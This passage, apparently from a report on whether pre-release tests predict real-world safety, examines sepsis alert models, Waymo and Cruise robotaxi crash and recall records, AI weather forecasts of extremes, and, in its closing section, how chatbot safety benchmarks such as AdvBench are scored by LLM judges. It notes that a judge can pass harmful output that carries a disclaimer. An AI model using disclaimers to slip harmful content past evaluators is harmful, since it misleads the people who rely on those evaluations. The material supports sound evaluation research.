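A threshold that suits one hospital can fail at another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Emory needed a threshold of 37 and Michigan needed 14, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% with Emory's threshold. The results also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on those early scores. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, and the model gives no usable warning for them.

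The measured rate of false alarms depends on how researchers count them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many validations judge each patient only once, by the highest score. Counted that way, 13% to 26% of the alerts in the four systems were correct. But a nurse sees individual alerts and wants to know whether the patient is about to get worse. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore also counted each score above the threshold separately and looked for sepsis in the next 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 such scores to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

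The definition of sepsis also limits the test. Sepsis-3 requires doctors to have ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a case. The test therefore can't show whether the model finds patients whom doctors overlook completely. An alert can also affect whether a patient counts as a case. If it leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are already failing for another reason, the patient then meets the criteria and the alert looks correct. An alert that leads to treatment early enough to prevent organ damage, however, will look like a false alarm. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that these effects were small or cancelled out.

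Even the time of onset is open to dispute. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory, the new model's median warning came 1.9 hours before onset. That is late by the clinicians' standard, but still earlier than Emory's doctors acted in practice.

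By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### TREWS and the search for an effect on deaths

An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but hospitals use alerts to prevent deaths. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tried to measure the effect on deaths for another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Clinicians are meant to open a page and confirm or dismiss each TREWS alert. The version at one hospital alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which makes alerts later but more reliable. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on two years of use at five hospitals, with 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters. TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. These figures are not directly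 comparable with Epic's, because the patients and methods of identifying sepsis differed.

Roy Adams and colleagues' 2022 study of deaths followed 6,877 sepsis patients who had triggered an alert before receiving antibiotics. In 4,220 cases a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. After adjustment for differences such as age and severity of illness, the death rate in this group was 3.3 percentage points lower than among the other 2,657.

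Nobody assigned patients to the two groups at random, and every patient in both groups had triggered an alert. The study therefore compares quick and slow responses to TREWS, not hospitals with and without it. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will probably confirm the alert quickly, and would have treated the patient quickly even without the software.

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, showed how large this bias could be. They placed imaginary alerts at random times in past emergency visits at two health systems. They then put 60% of the patients who already had a raised lactate result into a "prompt response" group and everyone else into a comparison group. In the first system, 3.3% of the prompt group and 6.4% of the comparison group died. In the second, the rates were 3.6% and 5.1%. The imaginary alerts could not have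 caused the difference, and it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for whether doctors had already measured lactate.

In their reply, *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'* (2022), Adams, Henry and Saria argued that no doctor would respond to random alerts in this way. In their own data, doctors had ordered a lactate test before the alert for 74% of the patients in the prompt group and 65% of the others, a much smaller gap than in the coin-flip exercise. Adjusting for these orders and for how busy the hospital was reduced the difference in deaths from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 4.5.

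This makes it unlikely that earlier tests and orders explain the whole difference. But a doctor's suspicion doesn't always lead to an order, and no adjustment can remove the effect of suspicions that left no record. The same figures show that about 70% of these patients had a lactate order before TREWS raised the alarm. By the strictest standard that Kamran and colleagues applied to Epic's model, then, most of these alerts came after doctors had begun to act.

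Both sides had commercial ties. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded the start-up Healcisio, and Saria is affiliated with the company Bayesian Health. The two sides agree that the question needs randomised trials. In the simplest design, the software would calculate a score for every patient but show alerts for only half of them, chosen at random. Doctors' suspicions would then be about equally common in both halves, and a difference in deaths too large to be chance would be due to the alerts.

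## Self-driving cars

About one person dies on US roads for every 92 million miles driven. A company with a few hundred driverless test cars can go years without a death and still know little about how often its cars would kill someone. Researchers have therefore turned to simulations, and to the more frequent crashes that injure people or set off airbags. The best-documented case is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet. It runs driverless taxis in several US cities and, unlike most of its competitors, publishes how far they drive.

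### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

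This only shows that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. To show that it is better, the required distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human one, n is 11 billion miles. If it is 5% lower, n is 215 billion, or nearly 10,000 years for the hundred cars.

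Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate similar to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

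Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release, but their largest mileage estimates are for detecting small improvements. A fleet with a death rate 90% below that of human drivers would have a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, compared with 9% for a fleet with a rate only 20% below. A commercial service can drive enough miles to recognise a very large improvement, but it would already be carrying passengers by then.

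The fatality rate for human driving fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. A self-driving fleet that matches today's human drivers may therefore not match those of ten years from now.

### Old miles and new software

These formulas treat all the miles as if the same system had driven them, but robotaxi companies update their software every few weeks or months. The failure rate of a new version is

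new rate = old rate − rate of the faults removed + rate of the faults added

Miles driven before a software update put an upper limit on the old version's failure rate, but they give no information about faults the update added. If an update changes very little, it may be reasonable to assume that it adds few faults, but that assumption needs other evidence.

Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. In some cars, the updated software wrongly identified the car as blocking a stopped school bus, and the car drove on while children could be crossing. The problem first appeared with that release, according to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety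 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Even a perfect record for the earlier versions would therefore not have revealed it.

If each software version were judged only on its own miles, there would be little evidence that it was safe. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. At three million miles a week, a version used for eight weeks would cover 24 million miles. If no one died in that time, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, 11 times the human average in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

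Waymo combines all software versions in its published crash rates because splitting the data by version would make the rates less certain. It uses simulations and other tests to assess each new release separately before use. Combining versions is a sensible way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far. The combined rate is reliable evidence about the next release only to the extent that the pre-release tests catch new faults.

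### Replaying fatal crashes

In a simulator, developers can put every new version of their software through the same dangerous situations. In a 2021 study, Waymo's John Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, choosing only crashes in which someone died. They then simulated what would have happened if Waymo's software had replaced one of the drivers.

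The software could take the role of initiator or responder in a simulated crash. If one driver runs a red light and hits another who has the right of way, the first is the initiator and the second is the responder. Waymo reports that its simulated car avoided all of the crashes as initiator and 82% as responder.

The 100% result is less impressive than it looks, because a car that stops at red lights and keeps to the speed limit would not start many of these crashes. The 82% result comes from a harder test, since the other driver still makes the mistake and the software has to react in time.

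Later results on real roads fit this pattern, and the software helped least where the replay predicted it would. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, and 97% fewer that involve no other vehicle. The reduction is only 48% for rear-end crashes, where a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

A replay of past crashes cannot measure the new crashes that the software would cause in situations that human drivers handle safely, because those situations are not in the crash records. Suppose human drivers have 100 fatal crashes over some distance, and the software would avoid 90 of them but cause 30 new ones in such situations. The true reduction is 60%, but the replay gives 90%.

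The result of a replay also depends on where it begins. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. According to the company's model, an attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14. This is a fair comparison of braking, but it starts with the car already going 17 miles an hour, so it does not settle whether a careful driver would have been going that fast past double-parked cars as children arrived at school. NHTSA is investigating how the software is meant to behave in that setting.

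### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had published collision statistics for its first driverless miles that compared well with those of human drivers. In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit the person. It then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over to get out of traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). The pedestrian was critically injured.

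Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision. The software did it here because its collision detection could go wrong when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. California withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company suspended its driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

In a chronology filed with NHTSA, Cruise estimated that without a fix, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that appears once in 10 million miles has about a 10% chance of appearing in a fleet's first million miles, and one that appears once in 100 million has about a 1% chance. But if each of Cruise's 950 vehicles drove 100 miles a day, such a collision could happen about once every three and a half months to three years.

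The fault was also compatible with good overall statistics. Even if it caused a serious injury every 10 million miles, it would add only 0.1 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 per million miles. Cruise's cars could have been safer than human drivers on average while having a fault that hardly any human driver shares. A collision also counts the same in a simple tally of crashes whether the car then stays where it is or drags someone along the road.

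### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its safety page compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault.

| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
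| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals were calculated from the counts, assuming the human rates are exact. The reductions are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists.

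The serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes. Waymo uses police reports to classify crashes as serious, and marks a crash as unknown if it can't obtain the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver." That is consistent with the figure for serious injuries, but for injuries of any kind, human drivers have five to six times as many crashes.

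The expected numbers come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For the injury figure, it also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. If it counted only once, the human rate would look much too low, because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average.

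### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, tested the claim with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes of self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

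The agreement on injuries, 81% and 82%, hides a large difference between the human benchmarks. Here are the rates by city, in injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Waymo cars, to June 2026 | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, IIHS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

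Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is more than five times as high as IIHS's. The correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its figure towards the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it makes the size of the reduction depend heavily on the weighting.

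Waymo's injury rate is still 47% to 63% below the lower IIHS rates in each of the four cities. The comparison is rough because the periods differ. It is also biased against Waymo, because the company has to report every alleged injury, while the IIHS figures for human drivers include only injuries in police records.

Empty cars make the comparison more favourable to Waymo. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to account for most of the reduction in injury crashes.

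A third dispute is over which drivers to compare the cars with. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car with a lower rate isn't necessarily safe. The campaign group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a higher rate of serious ones. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects that finding. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that the result would be sensitive to how each one is classified.

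The record supports the claim that Waymo's service has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary streets in the areas where it has operated at scale. The claim does not extend to freeways, snow or other companies' cars. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies because they do not publish enough mileage data. Its president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

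The claim doesn't cover deaths either. Human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 271 million miles at the national rate, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't publish deaths separately. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has long studied the safety of self-driving cars, estimates in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take a billion miles to know.

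### Stopping for school buses

In the United States, drivers must usually stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. A fault in Waymo's August 2025 software release could cause its cars to drive on despite these signals, and the first known case was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

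By then Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault. None of the incidents had caused a collision, so they added nothing to the crash totals. An illegal pass turns into a crash only if a child steps out at that moment. If this happened in one pass out of 1,000, 50 passes would have only a 5% chance of producing a crash. Even then, a crash would have raised Waymo's count of injury crashes only from 183 to 184.

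The evidence came from cameras on the buses. Blad reports that the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026, and that violations continued after the fix. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, a count that begins before the faulty release.

One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone would not have found this failure, because the software had stopped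 the car and requested help.

Waymo can fairly point out that human drivers also break this rule, and that its cars pass safely through thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If there are 3,000 encounters a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks is one citation per 1,750 encounters. But a violation is cited only if somebody notices it, so the true violation rate was probably higher. Comparing Waymo with human drivers would require the human violation rate per encounter, which crash records do not contain.

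On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after the fix was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, although schools were on summer holiday for part of that period.

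### Construction zones on freeways

A second fault returned after Waymo tried to correct it. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars in Arizona and California failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways. The company paused freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. NHTSA's recall notice says the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone and "continue driving at speed".

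After freeway rides later resumed, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near San Francisco on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five markets that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

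The California DMV has barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways until the company demonstrates that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers can't resolve the department's concern because it leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a statistical result.

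## AI weather forecasts

AI weather models that did well on past data have mostly done well in real use. A weather service learns within days whether a forecast was right, while a robotaxi company can wait years for enough serious crashes to judge its software. The main doubts concern extreme weather, for which people most need warnings.

Weather services have traditionally relied on physics-based models, which use supercomputers to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. One of the most accurate is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI weather models instead learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute.

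### Training and testing on past weather

Most of these models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's hour-by-hour reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. ERA5 combines historical observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, describes how ECMWF's own AI model, the AIFS, uses this data:

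1. The model receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts its state six hours from now.
2. During training, the software compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. For a longer forecast, the model uses its own prediction as the new starting point. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

Developers then test the model on hindcasts, which are forecasts of past weather, for years after the training period. One common score is the root mean square error:

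RMSE = √(mean of (forecast − actual value)²)

Many services also want to know the range of possible outcomes, so they run an ensemble of slightly different forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the members of an ensemble, xᵢ, with the actual value y:

CRPS = mean of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × mean of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first part penalises members that are far from the outcome. The second rewards spread, so an ensemble whose members agree on a wrong forecast gets a worse score. Lower is better for both measures.

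*GraphCast* (2022) reports that its model beat the most accurate physics-based single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets. This comparison contains a small data leak. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) points out that ERA5's values for midnight and noon use observations from up to nine hours later. The data that ECMWF uses to start its own forecasts include observations from only up to three hours later. An AI model that starts from ERA5 therefore has information that would not be available in time for a real forecast. In real use, the models start from a weather service's current data, so the leak disappears.

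### Results in daily use

ECMWF put the AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025, alongside the IFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the AIFS outperforms the IFS for the vast majority of variables and lead times. However, the IFS ensemble predicted wind speed near the ground substantially better than the AIFS ensemble did at more than 9,000 weather stations between July and November 2025, although statistical corrections to both sets of forecasts closed much of the gap.

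Hurricane forecasts provide a separate check. Google DeepMind released a hurricane model in June 2025. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), it learned from global weather data and 45 years of cyclone records. The US National Hurricane Center compares every forecast with the storm's path as reconstructed afterwards. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give these average errors for the 2025 season, in nautical miles:

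| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day ahead | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 26 | 67 | 173 | 28 | 45 | 87 |
| Official forecast | 31 | 81 | 169 | 27 | 53 | 112 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 38 | 103 | 175 | 35 | 71 | 136 |
| US global model, physics-based | 46 | 129 | 362 | 30 | 78 | 159 |

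The center's forecasters began using AI models as guidance during the season, so the official forecast is not an independent competitor. The two physics-based models are a better comparison, and DeepMind's model beat both at every lead time shown. It also did well on intensity. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, its average wind speed error was 14.6 knots, the same as the official forecast's, compared with 26 and 30 knots for the two physics-based models.

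Some seasons are harder to forecast than others, so the center also calculates skill relative to a simple baseline. For tracks, the baseline uses only past storm behaviour and the storm's current motion:

skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline error three days ahead in the Atlantic was 294 nautical miles. Skill, the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline error, was 77% for DeepMind's model and 56% for the US global model. In 2025, comparing errors with the baseline mattered most for intensity forecasts. Official intensity errors in the Atlantic were 40% to 50% above the five-year average for forecasts of 60 hours or more, but skill stayed near its record because the storms were unusually hard to predict.

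One season is a small sample. The three-day figures for the Atlantic come from 103 forecasts of about a dozen storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to have similar errors. The lead has continued, however. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports interim figures up to 6 September 2026 from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. In them, DeepMind's track forecasts were ahead of those from all other publicly available models in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific.

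### Why past results carry over

A model that forecasts twice a day produces 730 global forecasts a year, each covering many separate weather systems. Weather in neighbouring places and on consecutive days is correlated, but the sample is still far larger than one hospital's patients or a year of trading. Forecasters also learn of errors quickly and can compare models before depending on them. The National Weather Service says the National Hurricane Center tested AI tools with its partners before using any for operational decisions.

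The physics of the atmosphere doesn't change, and the climate changes little in the few years between training and use. Weather also doesn't react to forecasts, whereas a share price rises today if every trader learns that it will rise tomorrow. Developers score hindcasts with the same measures that weather services use in operation, such as the error in temperature or in a storm's position, so a good score isn't a proxy for some other property.

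The model's input data can still change abruptly. After a good start in operation, the AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system. Pinnington calls the problem "Rain Pox" and traces it to an upgrade of the IFS that changed the soil moisture values in the AIFS's starting data. The AIFS had learned an unphysical link from soil moisture to rainfall. This was a distribution shift caused by software, and hindcasts with the old soil values could not have exposed it. ECMWF corrected the starting data and retrained the model with less weight on soil moisture, which also slightly improved its scores.

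### Cyclones missing from the training data

ERA5 covers only a few decades of detailed observations, so some possible storms are missing from it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) imitated this gap by removing strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model from Nvidia. They trained five copies of the model on each of five data sets and tested them on 20 later cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class.

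The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, they counted storms below 970 hectopascals (hPa) as Category 5. To remove Category 3 to 5 storms, they deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
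| A quarter removed at random, strong cyclones kept | About as good |
| Category 3–5 cyclones removed everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Removed only in the western Pacific | Many storms there well below 970 hPa |
| Removed only in the North Atlantic | Many storms there well below 970 hPa |

The random removal shows that having less data didn't cause the failure. When a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the model trained without strong cyclones predicted that the cyclone would weaken. Keeping deep storms from higher latitudes in the data didn't help, because different processes drive them. Keeping strong cyclones from another ocean improved the forecasts, although they were still worse than with the complete data.

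On standard scores, the models trained with and without strong cyclones were about equally accurate for global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the strongest cyclones. A developer who looked only at these scores would have missed the problem.

The experiment used one fairly old model. Sun and colleagues expect newer ones to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way, but the study did not test them. Real training sets also contain Category 5 storms, so the result applies to storms unlike any that the model was trained on, from any region.

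### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested existing models on record-breaking weather instead of retraining them. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with neighbouring grid points counted separately. They compared GraphCast and two Chinese AI models, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

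Across all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except Pangu-Weather for temperature. For record-breaking events, HRES was better at almost all lead times, especially short ones. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

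The overall score could not show this. The test covered 244,450 places on land at 732 times, or about 179 million values, and roughly one in 1,100 of these was a heat record. If a model's typical error were the same everywhere and then doubled on every heat record, its overall RMSE would rise by only 0.14%.

Rare storm tracks show a similar pattern. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse when a storm turned suddenly.

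### A reply from probabilistic forecasts

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison with HRES was unfair. Suppose the temperature in three days is equally likely to be 34°C or 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 38°C, and so will never predict the record. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it might forecast either value. HRES will therefore look better whenever the record falls, even if both systems have the same information.

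Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also counting false alarms, and HRES still did better than the AI models. But counting false alarms does not remove the difference between forecasting an average and forecasting a single possible outcome.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles over all of 2022, testing two AI systems from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, against the IFS ensemble. Three days ahead, the AI systems' probabilities for record heat had Brier scores 24% and 21% lower than those of the IFS. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not), so lower is better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

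A simple statistical correction lowered the IFS's figure on this measure to between 9% and 16%, which means that many of its misses came from a correctable bias. The corrected IFS still had worse Brier scores than the AI systems, partly because it predicted records too often.

The result also depends on which data count as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational data 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the IFS predicted records better than the AI systems at some lead times. Against weather station data, the AI systems again did better, but about half of the station records were hotter than every member of their ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS. Some of these misses probably occur because a station can be hotter than the average of the area around it.

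The physics-based IFS ensemble has improved since 2022. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that an upgrade in November 2024 improved its CRPS for winter temperatures in the northern hemisphere by 11% one day ahead and 2% ten days ahead. The lead measured in 2022 may therefore not apply to today's systems.

Wessel and colleagues make a strong case that AI ensembles can forecast record heat well, but they did not test cold or wind. Their findings are compatible with the cyclone experiment, in which FourCastNet could use what it had learned in one region to forecast another. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be ordinary a few hundred miles away, so the ensembles may also have learned from other regions. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out problems with weather beyond the training data.

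Cyclone winds remain difficult to forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But both FGN and GenCast tended to make peak winds too weak, perhaps partly because ERA5 itself underestimates them. DeepMind's hurricane model, which also learned from cyclone records, did not have this problem and matched the official intensity forecasts in the Atlantic.

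### What this means for warnings

A model with a lower average error is usually the better choice for an ordinary week. But a warning service needs to know how often the model misses dangerous events, which the average hardly reflects. In the cyclone experiment, the model trained without strong storms forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with nothing to show that the forecast was unreliable. People might then fail to evacuate when they should. A bank's risk model fitted to calm years fails in much the same way.

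Weather services can limit this risk by keeping physics-based models and human forecasters. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and learned models in parallel. ECMWF does so, and in May 2026 it announced upgrades to both its physics-based model, the IFS, and its learned model, the AIFS. The hurricane center's forecasters detected more episodes of rapid strengthening in Atlantic storms between 2023 and 2025 than the models in Cangialosi and colleagues' comparison did.

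Another approach is to add artificial extremes to the training data. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered simulation, the storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest training models on such storms, but researchers would still have to test whether this improves forecasts of real extremes.

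Developers can also repeat Sun and colleagues' experiment on their own models by removing the strongest events from the training data, retraining, and testing on those events. This reveals a failure to extrapolate before a real storm does, but it takes a lot of computation. Each of the 25 copies of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four graphics processors, and newer models need much more computation.

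## Safety benchmarks for language models

Companies rely heavily on benchmarks made up of dangerous or delicate requests to judge a chatbot's safety before releasing it. Unlike weather services, which soon learn whether a forecast was right, these companies rarely learn what people did with a chatbot's answer.

### From a list of requests to a release decision

AdvBench, which researchers published in 2023, is a list of 520 requests for harmful help. Scoring a model on it takes three steps:

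1. Send each request to the model, usually as the only message in the conversation.
2. Have a judge, usually another language model, label each response as harmful or not.
3. Divide the number of harmful responses by 520.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) includes the instructions its judge received for AdvBench and five other benchmarks. The judge answers "yes" if the response provides harmful or actionable help and "no" if the model refuses, redirects the user or stays too vague, but it doesn't rate severity.

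Judges also make mistakes. Business Standard reports that the AI company Anthropic has warned that a judge may pass a harmful response because it contains a disclaimer. If a judge finds no harmful responses on AdvBench, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.58% on the failure rate. If the judge recognises only 80% of harmful responses, the bound rises to 0.72%.

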